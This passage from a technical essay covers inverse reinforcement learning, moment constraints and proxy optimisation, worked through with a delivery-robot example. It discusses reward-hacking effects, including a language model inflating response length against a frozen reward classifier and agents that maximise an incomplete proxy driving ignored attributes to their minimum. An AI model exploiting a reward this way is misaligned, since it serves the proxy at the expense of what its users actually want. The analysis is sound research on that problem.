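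If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error of the linear approximation. For the recipient with u(10) = 1, u(20) = 0.9 and u(30) = 0, the best linear function of delivery time is wrong by 0.2 at each of the three times. A human courier who uses the mix (0.4, 0.6, 0) gives this recipient an expected utility of 0.94. A robot that matches the 16-minute mean with (0.7, 0, 0.3) gives them 0.70, a loss of 0.24.

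Another objection, from *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), is that the guarantee depends on how the designer scales the features. If the robot records time in hours, a six-minute error is only 0.1, and the algorithm may stop before correcting it. An exact match would avoid this problem, but real algorithms stop at some tolerance.

### The least committed match

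Many policies usually match the expert's averages, and Abbeel and Ng leave open which one to use. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match. The solution has the familiar exponential form, with the probability of a path proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the path's feature totals. The multipliers θ become the inferred reward weights. They are found by the same gradient ascent as before, which here also maximises the probability the model assigns to the demonstrations.

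This method infers a reward of −0.064 per minute from the human courier's ten deliveries, which averaged 16 minutes. It also reproduces the robot's earlier policy, (0.554, 0.292, 0.154), which sends 15% of parcels by a route the human never used.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used to train the model, its most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. A model that always predicted the fastest route reached 72.4%, and the best competing IRL model reached 77.7%. The researchers then converted the weights into seconds of driving. Each additional road segment, for example, counted the same as 1.4 extra seconds, whatever its length.

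### Which averages to match

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, show that the choice of averages affects how fast errors grow over a long task. They compare three choices. The learner can act in the environment and match the expert's total features. It can work only from recordings and match long-run values, by comparing the total reward that its own action and the expert's would lead to from each recorded state. Or it can act in the environment and ask the expert what they would have done in each state it reaches.

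Let T be the number of steps and ε the average matching error per step:

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Largest loss, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature totals | An environment or simulator | εT |
| Long-run values, from recordings | Recordings only | εT² |
| Long-run values, with an expert to ask | An environment and an available expert | εHT |

H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. With 100 steps, an error of 0.001 and a recovery time of 5, the three expressions give 0.1, 10 and 0.5.

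The square in the second row arises because the average error on recorded states can understate the loss a mistake causes. Suppose a robot has to walk along a cliff for T steps, the expert never steps off, and the learner steps off at the start with probability q. On the recorded states, this is an error on one step out of T, so the average error is q/T. But a fall ruins all T steps, so the expected loss is qT, which is T² times the average error. If the error is measured on the learner's own walks instead, every step it spends at the bottom counts as a mismatch, and the average error is about q.

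The better guarantee is harder to achieve because the learner has to consider whole courses of behaviour. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there can be about a million courses, compared with only 40 options when choosing separately at each step. If the learner can't recover from a mistake, it may also have to make mistakes less often on longer tasks to keep the matching error small.

Matching the wrong average can also be disastrous. In another test, Swamy and colleagues used a simulated drone whose expert pilot avoided trees by swerving either left or right. The average of the two is straight ahead, so a learner that matched the mean action flew into a tree. A learner with features that rewarded swerving in either direction got through the forest. So a designer who uses demonstrations still has to choose suitable features.

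### Stated averages and observed ones

With moment constraints, the designer chooses the averages they want, whereas IRL takes the averages from what somebody did. This makes IRL helpful for skills that people have but can't put into numbers, such as driving. It is less useful when people want something that nobody has done yet. For example, if 7% of the biographies in an archive are about women, feature matching learns to produce 7%, and a designer who wants half has to specify that proportion.

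Observed averages also contain sampling error. Abbeel and Ng give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. For ten features, a discount of 0.99 and a loss of at most 5 out of a possible total of 100, it gives about 48,000 demonstrations at 95% confidence. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice.

An agent that learns from too few demonstrations can copy patterns that arose by chance. In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) describe an expert who always takes the same action, which leads to one of two places with equal probability. If the recordings happen to show a 60/40 split, the learner may try to reproduce that split by taking an action the expert never took.

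For N demonstrations of T steps each, the worst-case loss from matching averages is provably proportional to T/√N. For behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each state, it is proportional to T²/N. With 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, both expressions equal 1. Replaying the expert's known actions many times in a simulator reduces the effect of chance variation in the demonstrations and lowers the corresponding value to 0.1. A target that a designer states has no sampling error, but it may be wrong.

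The two approaches also treat the multipliers differently. In the courier's original problem, the multiplier of −0.064 per minute is a by-product that measures how strongly the robot has to shift its default route probabilities to reach 16 minutes. If the default were to use the routes 20%, 60% and 20% of the time, the same instruction would give −0.104. In IRL, the multiplier is the result, and the agent treats it as what a minute is worth to the person. That interpretation depends on an assumption about how the person would choose if they didn't care about time.

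### When the short route closes

The main reason to infer a reward is to use it in new circumstances. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) explains that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. Economists infer preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had hardly varied, so past data could not directly show what a cut would do. The economists instead estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. Rawat and Rust also report that Google Maps inferred a preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, which improved its routes by 16–24%.

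Suppose the courier's 10-minute route closes. No policy can then average 16 minutes, but a reward still ranks the remaining routes. With a reward of −0.064 per minute, the 20-minute route is about 1.9 times as likely as the 30-minute one, so the robot takes the 20-minute route 65.5% of the time and the 30-minute route 34.5% of the time, averaging about 23.5 minutes.

This answer isn't obviously good. A robot that got as close as possible to 16 minutes, or one that maximised the inferred reward, would always take the 20-minute route and be 3.5 minutes faster on average. The additional long trips come from the randomness in the maximum-entropy model. That randomness may be realistic if the aim is to predict a human courier, but a user who wants parcels delivered would probably prefer the robot to leave it out.

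Whether the user wants any automatic answer depends on where the 16 minutes came from. If the company promised customers a 16-minute average, it needs to know that it can no longer keep the promise, and it wouldn't find out if the robot kept following its inferred reward without reporting the problem. The robot could report the problem and use the 20-minute route until someone replies. If the 16 minutes came from watching a courier who was trying to be quick, it was only the result of the roads available at the time, and nobody wanted exactly 16 minutes.

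The difference is just as large when conditions improve. If a 5-minute route opens, the inferred reward lowers the mean to 11.2 minutes, while the constraint keeps it at 16. Equal use of the four routes would average 16.25 minutes, so a constrained robot with a uniform default uses them almost equally, and the share of 30-minute trips rises from 15% to 24%. A customer who only wants parcels quickly is better off with the reward.

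### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

These answers are only as good as the inferred reward, and demonstrations rarely identify a unique one. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it is compatible with any behaviour. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that this ambiguity matters more for some purposes than others. Any reward that helps an agent imitate someone will do if imitation is the only goal, but an agent that has to understand what someone wants needs the right reward.

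Suppose the courier's routes are 2, 4 and 6 kilometres long. A reward of −0.32 per kilometre then explains the courier's behaviour exactly as well as −0.064 per minute, so more recordings from the same streets would not show which reward is right. But if roadworks slow the shortest route from 10 minutes to 25, a robot with the distance reward still uses it 55% of the time, while one with the time reward uses it only 32%.

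*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from recordings of at least two experts transfers to any environment if the experts share a reward and their environments respond differently enough to their actions. For the courier, the second expert could work in a town where the shortest route is slow. The paper also gives a condition under which one expert is enough for small changes to the environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how well a reward transfers by its largest loss over a range of environments.

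When no more data is available, the agent has to choose among the rewards that fit the data it has. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), sort existing methods into three groups. The first picks any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. The second minimises the largest possible loss over all the rewards that fit, and the third minimises the average loss over them.

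The average turns out to be easy to work with. Expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward, or centroid. For the roadworks, with equal weight on the two explanations, the calculation is:

| Route | Minutes | Kilometres | Time reward | Distance reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 25 | 2 | −1.60 | −0.64 | −1.12 |
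| Middle | 20 | 4 | −1.28 | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| Longest | 30 | 6 | −1.92 | −1.92 | −1.92 |

An agent that uses the centroid takes the shortest route, despite the roadworks. It loses 0.32 if only time matters, whereas taking the middle route would lose 0.64 if only distance matters. An agent that minimises its largest expected loss would instead take the shortest route two thirds of the time and the middle route otherwise. It would lose about 0.21 on average, whether only time or only distance matters.

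The weights on the candidate rewards are hard to choose because no choice is neutral. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a common choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, can make some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They design weights that treat the expert's possible policies equally and derive an exact formula for the resulting centroid, so there is no need to sample rewards. However, they note that these weights may not treat policies equally in the new environment.

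Their method also accepts a limit on expected cost in the new environment. A company could therefore let the robot infer how its couriers trade off time against distance, and then set a limit on average tolls itself.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Inferring a reward requires a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. One common model assumes people always act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the optimality model doesn't tolerate any error in its assumptions. The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, meaning the inferred reward still leads to the right optimal policies. But no standard model tolerates a mistake about how the environment works or how much the person discounts the future. *Quantifying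 the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises exactly how far behaviour may differ from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given limit.

The optimality model can mislead an agent that observes a human courier using both the 10-minute and the 20-minute route. If time is the only feature, both routes can be optimal only if a minute is worth nothing. The agent would conclude that the courier doesn't care about time, although the courier may be mixing routes to meet a 16-minute average. An agent whose model allows for mixing can still mistake a limit on average time for a price per minute. With the earlier tolls, a courier who must average at most 16 minutes can behave like one who values a minute at €0.20, but they behave differently as soon as the toll rises.

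Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, give examples of other wrong assumptions. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the agent assumes they knew this, it will infer that they wanted a walk. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last possible day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting, a model that assumes noisy optimality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

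Better predictions don't necessarily fix such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the work leads to it may predict fewer. The taxi results call for caution for the same reason, because they measure how well the weights predict routes and not whether the drivers would endorse those weights.

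Demonstrations can reveal constraints as well as rewards, but inferring them raises similar problems. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two travellers crossing a small grid. One liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled trips, the algorithm distinguished the two preferences and correctly inferred that the water was forbidden. It also wrongly inferred that several ordinary squares were forbidden, because neither traveller had happened to visit them. A designer who states the constraint directly can avoid this mistake.

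### Inferring a reward for a language model

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, applied these ideas to language models. In their method, PARED, a designer describes each response by eight features: its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another model, its length, and how much it covers each of five topics. A simple classifier learns to tell expert responses from the language model's. Responses get a higher reward the more they resemble the expert's, and the language model trains on this reward with a KL penalty.

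The classifier uses 44 numbers: the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. If the averages of all 44 were the same for the expert and the model, the best-fitting classifier would give every response the same score, and the reward would no longer change the model. PARED is therefore also a moment method, and it takes its targets from demonstrations.

The demonstrations were 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and had another language model compare its responses with those of the original version:

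| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Ordinary training, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Ordinary training, then preference training (DPO) | 82.0% |
| Ordinary training, then PARED | 85.8% |

After ordinary training, learning how the expert balanced the features worked better than maximising the two scores. With a second model, Gemma 3-4B, maximising the scores worked better, reaching 75.9% compared with 61.8% for PARED.

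It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from matching the expert. The distance between Qwen's features and the expert's fell by 69% when Qwen started with PARED, but increased when it started from ordinary training, which gave the best win rate. The researchers warn that the judge's decisions may partly reflect a stylistic bias, and the experts were not human.

The most informative test for moment constraints concerned length. The expert's responses averaged 532 tokens (words or parts of words). After its first fit, the classifier generally scored longer responses higher. When the researchers froze it there, the model's responses grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and its win rate was 58.1%. When they kept refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses, the average stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.

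The frozen classifier rewarded length at a fixed rate, so the model had a reason to keep writing more even when its responses were already longer than the expert's. Refitting works more like adjusting a multiplier, because the reward for length can shrink or reverse once responses are too long. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen classifier and 84.6% for the refitted one. But the researchers could find and fix the fault only because length was one of the eight named features.

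## What information is lost when only some moments are given?

The courier's mean delivery time of 16 minutes is consistent with any share of 30-minute deliveries from zero to three in ten. A recipient would find all these mixes of delivery times equally good only if they valued a 20-minute delivery exactly halfway between a 10-minute and a 30-minute one.

### When the averages are enough

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent can produce any distribution over them. Suppose also that the user's utility function is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

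u(x) = α + w·φ(x)

If the user's utility is a constant α plus a weighted sum, with weights w, of the quantities whose averages are specified, its expected value is α + w·μ under every distribution that meets the targets μ. All feasible behaviour is then equally good, so the user loses nothing by stating only the averages.

No other utility function has this property if the constraints leave some room, meaning that at least one feasible distribution p gives every outcome a positive probability. To see why, fit a weighted sum of the features plus a constant to u by least squares, and let v(x) be the error at outcome x. Least-squares errors add up to zero, and so do their products with each feature:

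Σ v(x) = 0 and Σ v(x) φ(x) = 0

Adding a small multiple εv to p therefore leaves the total probability and all the required averages unchanged. But it changes the expected utility by ε Σ v(x) u(x) = ε Σ v(x)², which is positive unless the fit is perfect.

For the recipient with u(10) = 1, u(20) = 0.9 and u(30) = 0, the errors are about −0.13, 0.27 and −0.13. The robot can therefore raise the total utility of two deliveries from 1 to 1.8, without changing their mean time, by replacing one short trip and one long trip with two middle ones.

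The given moments can also determine expected utility because the agent has little or no choice, as when only one policy has a mean of exactly 10 minutes. In tasks with many steps, the environment may rule out some distributions that the proof assumes are possible.

### Finding the range

When the averages don't settle the expected utility, a linear program finds its highest possible value:

maximise Σ p(x) u(x), subject to Σ p(x) φ(x) = μ, Σ p(x) = 1 and p(x) ≥ 0

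The dual problem is

minimise α + w·μ, subject to α + w·φ(x) ≥ u(x) for every outcome x

The dual problem is to find a weighted sum of the features that is at least as high as u everywhere and has the lowest expected value. The targets alone determine the expected value of any such sum, and the expected value of u can't be higher. The minimum equals the highest expected value of u that a feasible distribution can reach. Swapping "maximise" and "minimise" and reversing the dual's inequality gives the lowest possible value.

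To find how often the courier might take 30 minutes, let u be 1 for a 30-minute delivery and 0 otherwise. The best upper bound is the line (t − 10)/20, which is 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three routes and 0.3 at the target of 16 minutes. The line touches u only at 10 and 30 minutes, so the mix that reaches the bound uses only those two routes. The best lower bound is the constant 0, which gives the familiar range from 0 to 0.3. Each minute taken off the target mean lowers the worst-case probability by five percentage points, because the upper line has a slope of 1/20.

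The statistician Bruno de Finetti called the underlying result the fundamental theorem of probability. *The fundamental theorem of prevision* (Lad, Dickey and Rahman) turns it into a linear program, extends it from events to other quantities, and allows bounds and orderings as inputs. *Generalized Chebychev Inequalities* (Smith, 1995) uses similar calculations in decision analysis to find what a few moments or percentiles already imply about the best strategy.

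### What further moments add

If the designer also fixes the variance, the courier has no freedom left. The variance is 24 + 200p₃ square minutes, where p₃ is the share of long trips, so if the variance is 44, p₃ must be 0.1.

This works because there are only three outcomes. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Cristi, Russo and Zhang, 2026) shows that with k fixed numerical outcomes, the averages of the first k − 1 powers determine the distribution, but the first k − 2 may not. For the courier's three times, the paper's construction gives two policies with the same mean of 20 minutes, one that takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability and one that always takes 20. With a hundred possible delivery times, a designer might need 99 moments.

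Suppose traffic can make a delivery take any non-negative number of minutes, and the designer wants to know how many deliveries could take 30 minutes or more. If the standard deviation is 7 minutes, 30 minutes is two standard deviations above the mean of 16. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to compare bounds. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the difference from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and skewness is the average third power.

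| What the designer fixes | Highest share of deliveries taking 30 minutes or more |
|---|---|
| Mean of 16 | 53% |
| Mean of 16, standard deviation of 7 | 20% |
| The same, with kurtosis at most 3 | 18% |
| The same, with kurtosis exactly 3 and skewness 0 | 11% |

A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and only 2.3% of it lies two or more standard deviations above the mean. So even when the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis are all correct, late deliveries can be nearly five times as common as a designer who assumes a bell curve would expect.

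The 20% comes from the same kind of dual problem. Let z be the distance from 16 minutes in standard deviations. The function (2z + 1)²/25 is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever z is 2 or more, so its expected value is at least the chance of a late delivery. Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, that value is (4 + 1)/25, or 20%. The function equals 0 at 12.5 minutes and 1 at 30 minutes, so in the worst case 80% of deliveries take exactly 12.5 minutes and the rest take exactly 30. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) notes that critics object that only such artificial distributions reach the bound. This objection is weaker for an agent that chooses its own behaviour, because a policy that mixes two delivery times is ordinary.

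Without an upper limit on outcomes, even infinitely many moments may not determine the distribution. Cristi and colleagues construct pairs of distributions that agree on every moment but whose medians, or 90th percentiles, differ by an arbitrarily large factor. A seller who knows only the moments of demand when ordering stock can therefore earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible profit. Every order, even a randomised one, has this result under some demand distribution with those moments.

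The distributions are extreme, though. If the two 90th percentiles are 1 and 3 minutes, the construction can include a delivery time of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ minutes, or 30 billion years. When outcomes have both an upper and a lower limit, the complete list of moments determines the distribution.

### How much of the wish was left unsaid

KL divergence gives another measure of the loss. Let a be the default, c the distribution the user really wanted, and p the feasible distribution closest to the default. If c satisfies the constraints, then

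KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity. It follows from the result about weighted sums, because ln(p(x)/a(x)) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Its average is therefore the same under c as under p, and that average is KL(p‖a). The rest of KL(c‖a) is the average of ln(c(x)/p(x)) under c, which is KL(c‖p).

The last term of the identity is the part of the wish that the constraints conveyed, and KL(c‖p) is the part they left out. For the courier with a uniform default, the mean of 16 conveys 0.124 nats whatever the user wanted:

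| What the user wanted | Distance from the default | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.426 | 0.302 (71%) |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.155 | 0.031 (20%) |
| (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.488 | 0.364 (75%) |

A difference of 0.302 nats means that if you watched a courier who follows (0.4, 0.6, 0) make ten deliveries, the evidence would typically favour that mix over the robot's by about 20 to 1.

Less information is lost with a better default. Suppose the robot's habit was to use the routes 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The distribution a user wants, (0.4, 0.6, 0), is then only 0.277 nats from the default, and giving the mean of 16 conveys all but 0.074 nats of that. The share lost falls from 71% to 27% because the default already puts most of its weight on the middle route.

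Nats measure how far the behaviour is from the wish, but not how much the difference matters. A recipient with u(20) = 0.5 loses no expected utility from the missing 0.302 nats, while one with u(20) = 0.9 loses 0.12. For utilities between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss to √(0.302/2), or about 0.39.

### What averages omit

Two language models can cause the same harm on average even if one's worst outputs are far more harmful. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole distribution of a model's harm with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's harm would be no higher at any percentile. Their method, RAD, adds up the amounts by which harm falls across the percentiles and requires the total to reach a set level. The resulting models were about as helpful as those from Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on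 a separate test set.

But the total leaves out percentiles where harm rises. If harm fell by 2 units at 99% of percentiles and rose by 300 at the top 1%, RAD would show an improvement of 1.98, even though average harm had gone up. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't by itself guarantee improvement at every percentile. A designer can give the upper percentiles more weight, but a rise there still doesn't count against the model.

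Good behaviour in one context can also offset bad behaviour in another, for example when a limit applies to harm averaged over prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They count a response as unsafe if its harm score is above 0. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average score was below 0 although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer.

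To fix this, they replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so that very safe responses no longer earn credit. This is still a moment constraint, but on a different feature. If the new feature's average is 0, practically every response is safe. The drawback is that 0 is the lowest possible average, and no finite multiplier can reach it exactly. Training reduced the number of unsafe responses but did not eliminate them.

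Separate averages also don't determine how often features occur together. If half of a program's biographies should be about women and 40% about scientists, the share about women scientists can be anything from 0 to 40%. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) uses two linear programs to work through a similar case. If one event has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.2, the probability that both happen or neither does can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

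Even the joint probabilities of every pair do not always determine the full distribution. Suppose three parcels are each late half the time, and every pair is late together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. If the number of late parcels is always even, all three are never late at once, but if it is always odd, all three are late a quarter of the time.

Averages over time omit the order of events. A heating system that must work 99% of the time could fail for 14 minutes every day, or for three and a half days in January. To rule out the long failure, the designer could add a feature that is 1 whenever the heating has been off for more than an hour. The agent then has to keep track of how long the heating has been off.

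Finally, a target does not specify how much harm missing it would do. An average of 17 minutes instead of 16 might mean a few complaints for one company and the loss of a contract for another. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) studies sellers who know only ranges for the first two moments of demand. Its model also needs the cost of each unsold item and of each item short, since the moments do not contain them. Two sellers with identical information about demand should order different amounts if running out costs one of them more.

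### Two attitudes to risk

The same loss occurs when an agent learns from behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study a case where the agent already knows what earns reward and only has to learn the person's attitude to risk. This attitude is a utility function of the total reward. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a wide gamble and a narrow one. Let us call two people who might be making the choice Ana and Ben:

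| Total reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the wide gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance in the narrow gamble | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ana's utility | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Ana cares about almost nothing except the top reward, while Ben also values a reward of 0.75. Both choose the wide gamble, so watching them would not reveal the difference. Now suppose a new gamble, with a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of nothing, replaces the narrow one. Both people value the new gamble at 0.597. The wide gamble is worth 0.505 to Ana and about 0.748 to Ben, so Ana switches and Ben does not. An agent that had learned Ben's utility function would choose wrongly for Ana.

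The wide and narrow gambles both have a mean reward of 0.5, so a robot that matched only the mean could have picked either. Matching the variance too would make it pick the wide gamble, but would not show what Ana wants after the change.

Observing a person in several environments narrows down which utility functions they could have. Lazzati and Metelli prove that knowing the person's best policies in every possible environment would identify the utility function exactly, though nobody could collect that much data. They also asked 15 members of their lab what each would do at every point of a small task, depending on how much they had already earned. Ten of them changed their answers with their earnings. Someone who gambles only when ahead and someone who gambles only when behind could both take a risk half the time, so the average would not distinguish them.

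### Which constraint to add

Adding a constraint lowers a worst case only if the constraint excludes every distribution that produces that worst case. With a mean of 16 minutes and a standard deviation of 7 minutes, up to 38% of deliveries could take 25 minutes or more. Limiting the kurtosis to 3 does not change this figure, because the worst distribution has a kurtosis of only 1.26. The same limit does help with rare, very long deliveries. Li and colleagues calculate how far above the mean the 99th percentile could be, and for the courier the limit lowers the highest possible 99th percentile from 86 minutes to 43.

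However, few people have a view about kurtosis, and a designer worried about 30-minute deliveries can limit their share directly. If the three-route courier may use the long route for at most 10% of parcels, the policy closest to the uniform default becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). For the user who wanted (0.4, 0.6, 0), this extra limit roughly halves the unsaid part, from 0.302 to 0.154 nats.

A designer who can't say which deliveries are too long may find it easier to judge the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, than the variance. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* derives exact bounds from the mean, the mean absolute deviation and the range of possible values. Suppose the average distance is 4 minutes. Deviations above and below the mean must balance, so the excess over the 16-minute mean averages 2 minutes per delivery. Each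 delivery of 30 minutes or more contributes at least 14 minutes of excess, so at most one in seven can take that long.

Asking about every combination of features is rarely practical. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs. Even when all the pairs are known, finding the tightest bounds on how many of the events happen together is NP-hard, according to *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables*, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

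A designer can instead use the linear program to decide what to ask the user. It returns the most extreme policies that the current constraints allow, such as (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3), and the user only has to say whether each is acceptable. If the user rejects the second because too many parcels take half an hour, the share of parcels that take that long is the next feature to constrain. If the user accepts both, a further constraint on the long route isn't worth asking for, even if it would greatly narrow the choice of policies.

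## What goes wrong when the constraints are mistaken or leave something out?

A designer who states a few averages will usually forget something that matters. The harm this does depends on whether the agent maximises or only has to reach a target, and on how close it stays to its default behaviour.

### An attribute nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent that maximises an incomplete objective. The state of the world, s, is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A person's utility U rises with every attribute, but so does a function C, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. The person gives the agent a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

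If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the agent could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

This can leave the person arbitrarily badly off if a further condition holds. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, maximising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an ignored attribute can fall low enough.

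In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that ignored attributes may not be able to fall that low, and that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. He proposes a simpler condition: some ignored attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. When this holds, maximising the proxy leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. In his example, utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can be negative, and the possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility is then 4.25, down from 6 for someone who started with 3 of each, but up from 4 for someone who started with 2 of each.

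In a LessWrong post, vojtakovarik argues that the assumption that cost rises with every attribute almost never holds in practice, because some changes, such as a better design, improve several things at once. This objection weakens the guarantee of harm, although an agent that has used up all such improvements may still face trade-offs.

### Reaching a target instead of a maximum

The proof needs an agent that always prefers a higher score. An agent that only has to reach a given level of happiness has no reason to go further, so it does not have to push beauty to its minimum. But it may still trade beauty away:

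| Required happiness | Most beauty possible | Least beauty possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4.25 (the maximum) | 0 | 0 |

For someone who starts with 3 of each, a target of 3.5 requires no loss of beauty, while a target of 4 requires losing at least one unit. With either target, the agent could let beauty fall to zero, because the target doesn't constrain it. A moderate target allows a good outcome, but the rule for choosing among feasible policies must ensure it.

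Naming every attribute solves this problem for a maximiser only if the trade-offs are also right. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it weighs them wrongly, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. They prove that for any outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some proxy that gives weight to all the attributes leads the agent there, but they do not estimate how likely such a proxy is.

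Small errors in the weights may do little damage. In a model from *Aspiration-based designs*, goods have true values cⱼ with total C, and the agent uses estimates ĉⱼ with total Ĉ. Maximising the proxy then loses

Σ cⱼ ln(cⱼ/ĉⱼ) + C ln(Ĉ/C)

The loss is C times the KL divergence between the true and the estimated shares. If two goods each have a value of 1, the loss is only 0.12 when the estimates are in the ratio 2:1, but 5.5 when the ratio is 1,000:1. The loss grows without limit as one estimate approaches zero, so in this model forgetting a good entirely is far worse than misjudging its weight.

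### What closeness to the default protects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent could hold every ignored attribute constant, gains on a suitable proxy would be gains in true utility, but nobody can list all those attributes. Minimum-KL selection approximates this without a list, because a small divergence from the default limits the change in every bounded feature, including those the designer never thought of.

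Let g be an omitted feature whose highest and lowest values differ by R. Its average can change by at most R times the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy and the default give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits this difference to the square root of half the KL divergence, so

|E_p[g] − E_a[g]| ≤ R √(KL(p‖a)/2)

The courier with a 16-minute mean is 0.124 nats from its uniform default, so the share of trips with any given property can change by at most 0.25. The share of long trips falls from 0.333 to 0.154, a change of 0.18. If the short route passes a school that the designer forgot about, the share of trips past it rises from 0.333 to 0.554, a change of 0.22, which is close to the limit of 0.25.

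The bound also weakens over many decisions, because the divergence adds up. Over 100 independent deliveries the divergence is 12.4 nats, and the bound for an event involving the whole day exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. For example, the robot almost never sends more than half of a day's 100 parcels past the school under the default, but it does so on about 84% of days under the new policy.

The same inequality limits how much good an agent can do. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that a language model's true reward can exceed the reference model's by at most the order of the square root of the KL divergence.

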